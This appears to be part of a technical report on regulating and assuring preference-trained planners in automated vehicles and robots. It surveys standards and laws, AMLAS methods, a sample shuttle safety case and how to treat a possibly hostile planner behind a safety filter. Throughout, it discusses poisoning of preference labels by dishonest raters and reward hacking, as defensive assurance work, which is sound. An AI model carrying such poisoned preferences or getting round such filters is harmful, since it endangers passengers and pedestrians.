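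A separate UN group is drafting a reference document on AI in vehicles that lists data poisoning among the risks, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The document gives examples of good practice and creates no legal duties. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that in October 2026 the Netherlands proposed an "AI management system" that would cover the data lifecycle, model development and changes. Under the proposal, manufacturers would not need re-approval for every model update, which would save a great deal of time but make their own checks on new labels more important.

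Two older UN regulations bind carmakers in the EU. Regulation 155 requires a cybersecurity management system that covers supplier risks, and Regulation 156 a system for managing software updates. Neither has a rule about preference labels, but an approval authority could reasonably use Regulation 155 to ask how a manufacturer protects its labelling tools.

The EU has had approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022, with a limit of 1,500 registrations per vehicle type each year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) was a step towards allowing unlimited numbers, but only for automated valet parking at up to 30 km/h. It also requires manufacturers to extend their safety management to suppliers and service providers that help develop the system. A company that supplies raters seems to be covered, although the clause doesn't mention labelling.

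Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 aims for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027. The Act also makes it an offence to give false safety information or withhold relevant safety information, which could matter to a developer that knows about tampered labels and doesn't disclose them.

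American federal standards mostly concern physical equipment. According to Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), NHTSA proposed in June 2026 that vehicles designed never to have a human driver could omit the brake pedal, but it treated whether the software brakes at the right moment as a separate question. That month it also withdrew AV STEP, a proposed voluntary oversight programme. NHTSA is now updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases and data governance, but the comment period runs until 31 July 2027. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill before Congress in mid-2026, would direct NHTSA to write safety regulations for automated vehicles.

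China has applied two mandatory standards, GB 44495-2024 on cybersecurity and GB 44496-2024 on software updates, to new vehicle types since January 2026. That month, China's delegate told the UN group that the country's regulation on automated driving builds on the UN draft and adds more detailed provisions.

### Voluntary standards for vehicles

Most technical standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, but a manufacturer that ignores them will have trouble defending its safety case.

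ISO 26262:2018 covers hazards caused by faults in a vehicle's electronics and software. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) points out that standards of this kind have traditionally failed to address machine learning. A reward model trained on false labels runs as programmed, so a search for malfunctions may find nothing.

ISO 21448:2022 is closer to the problem because it covers systems that work as designed but whose design is inadequate, such as a camera that low sun can dazzle. It leaves deliberate attacks to ISO/SAE 21434:2021, the cybersecurity standard, which has engineers list what an attacker could alter and estimate the harm. The labelling tool, the rater accounts and the stored labels belong on that list.

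In a large company, this division can leave some false labels unchecked. The safety team may assume that the security team is watching for them, while the security team looks for intruders and ignores raters who logged in properly. One person should therefore be responsible for all false labels, whether they are mistakes or attacks.

ISO/PAS 8800:2024 is probably the most useful of these documents for a reward model, because it covers the safety of AI in road vehicles, including how developers specify, collect and check data. (A PAS is a publicly available specification, not a full ISO standard.) UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, sets out what a safety case should address but doesn't set a minimum level of driving performance.

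### Standards and law for robots

ISO 10218:2025 covers industrial robots in two parts, one for the robot and one for the complete installation. It deals with contact limits, safety functions and cybersecurity, but not with how to train a policy. ISO 13482:2014 covers personal care robots, including machines that help people move, and it predates the 2017 procedure for learning from comparisons. ISO has been revising it, so an assessor should check which edition a certificate refers to.

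Neither standard fits humanoids well, because cutting power to a machine that must balance can make it fall on someone. ISO is developing ISO 25785-1 for such robots. Until it is available, a humanoid's manufacturer has to build much of the safety case from general machinery principles.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, will apply to robots from 20 January 2027, replacing a directive from 2006. It requires manufacturers to protect safety-critical software and data against accidental or deliberate corruption. It also requires independent assessment when a machine-learning system with "self-evolving behaviour" performs a safety function. If a hand-written filter performs every safety function, the manufacturer could argue that its learned planner doesn't need this assessment.

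### What the EU AI Act requires on poisoning

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Where appropriate, their developers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, meaning attempts to manipulate the training data. Article 10 also covers honest errors. It requires data to be as free of errors as possible, and it requires developers to manage processes such as annotation and labelling.

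Article 15's general security duty concerns "unauthorised third parties", so it may not cover a dishonest rater, who is authorised to enter labels. The sentence on data poisoning has no such limit, so the sensible reading is that it covers bribed raters as well as intruders. No court has settled the point, so a developer should not build a safety case on the assumption that bribed raters are excluded.

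Articles 10 and 15 of the AI Act apply directly to few of the machines that learn from preferences. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, moved machinery to the part of the Act where they do not apply directly. The European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The rules on poisoning for a factory arm or household robot that counts as machinery will therefore come from machinery law.

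Vehicles under type-approval law were already in that part of the Act. Articles 10 and 15 don't bind a carmaker directly, but the Commission must take their requirements into account when writing future vehicle rules on AI safety components. The provisions creating this duty have applied since 27 July 2026, after the Commission adopted its March changes on automated driving.

Articles 10 and 15 will still apply directly to some robots, such as a rehabilitation exoskeleton that is a medical device, if it needs independent assessment and its AI is a safety component or the device itself. The high-risk rules will apply to products of this kind from 2 August 2028, and to the Act's separate list of high-risk uses, such as emotion recognition, from 2 December 2027. Before the 2026 amendment, the rules were due to start applying in August 2026.

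### How far each text covers preference labels

In the table, "indirectly" means that a general duty could cover the matter but the text has no dedicated rule for it.

| Text and status in December 2026 | Training data | Deliberate manipulation | Human labels | Retraining after approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262:2018, voluntary | Indirectly | Left to cybersecurity work | Not addressed | General change management |
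| ISO 21448:2022, voluntary | In guidance | Left to cybersecurity work | Indirectly | Monitoring and reassessment |
| ISO/PAS 8800:2024, voluntary | Yes | Mostly left to cybersecurity work | Labelling in general, not preferences | Yes |
| ISO/SAE 21434:2021, voluntary | Indirectly | Yes, for vehicle systems in general | Indirectly | Indirectly |
| UL 4600, voluntary | Yes | Indirectly, through security planning | Indirectly | The safety case must be kept current |
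| UN Regulation 155, binding in the EU | Indirectly | Yes, for cyberattacks in general | Not addressed | Continuing risk management |
| UN Regulation 156, binding in the EU | Not addressed | Protects the update process | Not addressed | Yes, when the update changes vehicle software |
| UN Regulation 185, not yet in force | Indirectly, through safety management | Indirectly | Indirectly | Safety management and monitoring |
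| EU automated-vehicle approval rules, in force | Indirectly, including suppliers | Indirectly | Indirectly | Changes may need a new or extended approval |
| EU AI Act, Articles 10 and 15, high-risk duties from 2027 and 2028 | Yes | Yes, by name | Labelling in general, not preferences | A substantial modification needs a new assessment |
| EU Machinery Regulation, applies from January 2027 | AI requirements due by August 2028 | Corruption of safety-critical software and data | Not yet addressed | A substantial modification needs a new assessment |
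| ISO 10218:2025, voluntary | Not addressed | Cybersecurity of the robot | Not addressed | Indirectly, through risk assessment |
| ISO 13482:2014, voluntary | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed | Indirectly, through risk assessment |
| US federal vehicle rules, in force | Not addressed | Only if it creates a safety defect | Not addressed | No prior approval; recall duties apply |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024, partly in force | Indirectly | Indirectly | Not addressed | The government can change or withdraw an authorisation |
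| China's GB 44495 and GB 44496, in force for new types | Indirectly | Yes, for cyberattacks in general | Not addressed | Yes, for software updates |

### AMLAS and its extension to reinforcement learning

Since the rules leave so much open, a developer needs a method for deciding what to prove. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) provides templates for safety arguments and a process for gathering the evidence. The process has six stages, covering the component's role, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. If the team finds a problem at a later stage, it goes back to an earlier one.

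AMLAS suits models trained on a fixed dataset. Imrie and colleagues adapted it for reinforcement learning, where a policy generates much of its own data by acting. In their version, AMLAS-RL, the data stage produces plans for training, internal testing and verification. A separate team writes the verification plan, which the developers don't see while they build the system. The developers record the reward function in a log, and the verifiers look for scenarios that could expose reward hacking.

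A preference-trained planner needs both the original AMLAS and AMLAS-RL. The original AMLAS fits the reward model because that model learns from a labelled dataset, and AMLAS-RL fits the policy that then trains on the reward. With AMLAS-RL alone, the safety case would record which reward function the team used but would not show whether honest people supplied the labels behind it.

The AMLAS criteria for data are relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness. All but accuracy carry over easily to preference labels. The clips should resemble what the machine will meet, each hazardous situation needs enough comparisons, and the situations together should cover the intended use. Accuracy is harder to apply. Imrie and colleagues give an example in which at least three experts must check each skin image and label any doubtful case as cancerous. A driving team could copy this by recording every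 disputed crosswalk comparison as a preference for yielding. That would make the car more cautious, but those labels would reflect the team's policy rather than the raters' judgement, so the safety case should disclose the rule.

Imrie and colleagues demonstrated the method on a simulated delivery vehicle. The vehicle had to reach its goal in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones and hit an obstacle in no more than 10% of missions. In 1,000 internal trials, it reached the goal 60.2% of the time, spent an average of 15.9 steps in unsafe zones and hit an obstacle 7.6% of the time. The verifiers then ran 250 trials that began close to the obstacle. The success rate fell to 57.6% and the average time in unsafe zones rose to 23.5 steps, so Imrie and colleagues recommended returning to an earlier stage.

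The example shows why a separate team should choose hard starting positions, but a certifier should not accept the internal results as proof. An average of 15.9 steps doesn't show that every mission stayed below 20. A 60.2% success rate in 1,000 trials is also compatible with a true rate from about 57% to 63%, so it doesn't establish that the vehicle meets the 60% requirement.

(The formal requirements in the paper also contain a slip. The state number in the formula for reaching the goal is the one assigned to a collision, and the other formula has the reverse mistake. The reported results make sense, so this is probably a misprint, but a certifier should check for such swaps because they could make a formal verification tool approve the wrong behaviour.)

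### A sample safety case

Consider a driverless shuttle that carries passengers around a town at up to 10 m/s. Its planner learned from preference labels, and a hand-written filter checks each action. The developer's top claim might be:

*On its mapped route, in daylight and dry weather, the shuttle causes serious injury no more often than a competent human driver would, even if some of its preference labels are false.*

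The route and weather are part of the claim because the evidence may not hold elsewhere. Five supporting claims would be needed.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The filter keeps the shuttle able to stop for any obstacle it has detected, within stated limits on how others move | A proof, a check that the code matches it, brake tests and access records for the filter's settings | A worn brake or a road user who moves faster than assumed |
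| The sensors detect people reliably enough | Miss rates and position errors for each situation, measured on data that the planner's team did not use | An error shared by the planner and the filter |
| The filter and its backup cover the route's physical hazards | An independent hazard review and tests of every kind of stopping place | A kerb, bend or level crossing that the review missed |
| The labels have not taught serious harm that the filter allows | Rater records, repeated labelling by trusted people, tests of the total reward, retraining without each source and targeted driving tests | False labels in a situation that nobody checked |
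| The company will detect and correct a dangerous change | Monitoring by situation, saved versions and a timed rollback drill | An update that skips these checks |

The fourth claim is the weakest because many preferences have no right answer to check against, whereas the first three claims mostly concern things engineers can measure, such as braking distance. The evidence for it also covers only the situations somebody thought to examine.

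The developer can strengthen the safety case with little extra work by having trusted people repeat some of the comparisons. Repeating 100 comparisons in each of 40 hazardous situations would require 4,000 judgements. At five seconds each, these would take less than six hours, although writing reasons for the difficult ones would add time. The safety case should name the 40 situations so that the certifier can propose others.

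Engineers can also rely less on the labels. Enforcing a right-of-way rule at crosswalks, for example, would move that hazard from the fourth claim to the second, which they can test. But doing this for every social rule would bring back the problem that led them to learn a reward.

### Certify the filter, or assure the planner too?

One strategy is to treat the planner as untrusted. The developer assumes it may propose the worst possible action at any moment and asks the certifier to rely only on the filter, sensors and brakes. The main advantage is that nobody has to decide whether thousands of raters were honest. Those components are also much easier to examine than a neural network, and existing standards cover much of the work. The developer can also retrain the planner without redoing the filter's proof.

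The strategy fails for harms that the filter allows, such as hot coffee in someone's lap or an ambulance stuck behind a stationary car. It also requires a very reliable filter. Suppose the target is no more than one dangerous failure in a million hours, and the filter has to override the untrusted planner once an hour. The filter system may then fail at most once in a million interventions. Showing this with 95% confidence by testing alone would take about three million interventions without a failure. A proof can replace tests of the filter's calculation, but not tests of the sensors and brakes.

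The developer can instead assure the planner as well. If the developer can show that the planner needs the filter no more than once in 1,000 hours, the filter system can fail once in 1,000 interventions and still meet the target. Showing each of these rates with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 hours of representative driving without an intervention and 3,000 representative filter tests without a failure. This is a much smaller test programme, and the work on the planner also addresses some of the harms that the filter allows.

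But evidence about a learned planner goes out of date. If a new batch of false labels makes the planner need the filter once every ten hours, the expected rate rises to 100 dangerous failures per million hours, even though the filter hasn't changed. The strategy can also create false confidence, because a certifier who sees thorough rater records may hold the filter to a lower standard.

The EU's legal definitions could encourage developers to adopt the untrusted-planner strategy. Under the 2026 amendment, a component is a safety component if it performs a safety function or if its failure endangers people or property. A manufacturer could argue that a planner behind a good filter is not a safety component because none of its failures are dangerous. That argument may hold for an arm that sorts cardboard boxes at low speed, but not for one that hands people hot drinks.

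For the box-sorting arm, certifying the filter and treating the planner as untrusted is probably enough. A road vehicle also needs evidence about the preference labels, because a stopping-distance filter enforces only part of competent driving. The developer should still design the filter as though the planner were hostile, and concentrate that evidence on harms the filter can't prevent.

### Updates after approval

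A new reward model can change a car's behaviour without changing its hardware. Under UN Regulation 156, the manufacturer must assess whether a software update affects an approved system and, if it does, involve the approval authority. This duty applies once the manufacturer sends a retrained planner to cars, not while it is retraining the planner internally. The United States requires no federal permission before such an update, as long as the vehicle still meets federal standards.

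The AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. For a system that keeps learning after sale, changes that the developer planned and documented in the original assessment don't count as substantial modifications. An exoskeleton manufacturer could use this exemption by describing in advance how it will collect new comparisons, which gaits they may change and which tests each update must pass. An open-ended plan to "improve comfort" should not satisfy an assessor, because it would let any label change any gait.

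If a manufacturer lawfully sells the first unit of an exoskeleton model before 2 August 2028, it can keep selling that model without meeting the Act's high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the design. The amendment gives no specific test for when retraining counts as a significant change. The cautious course is to treat a new reward model as one whenever it alters safety-related behaviour, even though this discourages manufacturers from replacing labels they know to be bad.

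### Incident reports and recalls

American companies must report certain crashes involving automated driving to NHTSA, the most serious within five days of learning about them. In 2026 NHTSA sought approval to continue collecting the reports for another three years. In May, NHTSA opened an investigation into the developer Avride after reviewing its crash reports and videos, according to Covington. NHTSA was concerned about how the cars changed lanes and responded to other vehicles and to objects partly blocking the lane. Bad labels could cause faults like these, but so could many other things, and companies don't have to identify the raters in a crash report.

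Under the AI Act, developers of high-risk systems will generally have 15 days to report a serious incident, and less time after a death. The Commission must include similar duties in the new machinery requirements. Since September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has also required manufacturers of many connected products to give an early warning of severe security incidents within 24 hours. These products would include most robots but not type-approved cars. Deliberate tampering with a robot's training labels might qualify as a severe incident if it compromised the product's security, but an honest misunderstanding among raters would not, even if it made the robot equally dangerous.

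A developer that finds false labels before anyone is hurt may not have to file any of these reports, so it should set its own rule. For example, if an audit finds that labels about pedestrians have been altered, engineers could have two days to run the closed-loop tests and decide whether to restrict the fleet.

In the United States, a manufacturer that determines its vehicles have a safety defect must notify NHTSA within five working days, even if a software update can fix it. The duty applies whatever caused the defect, so the company can't wait to find out whether someone corrupted the labels deliberately. Makers of home robots sold in the US must report substantial hazards to the Consumer Product Safety Commission, normally within 24 hours of obtaining information about them. In the EU, authorities can order manufacturers to correct, withdraw or recall dangerous vehicles and machines.

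A recall caused by false labels may need a temporary rule or rollback within hours and a retrained planner weeks later. If engineers plan to remove a temporary rule once the new planner passes its tests, they should first give the approval authority or investigators evidence that the old behaviour has gone, including tests with the rule switched off.
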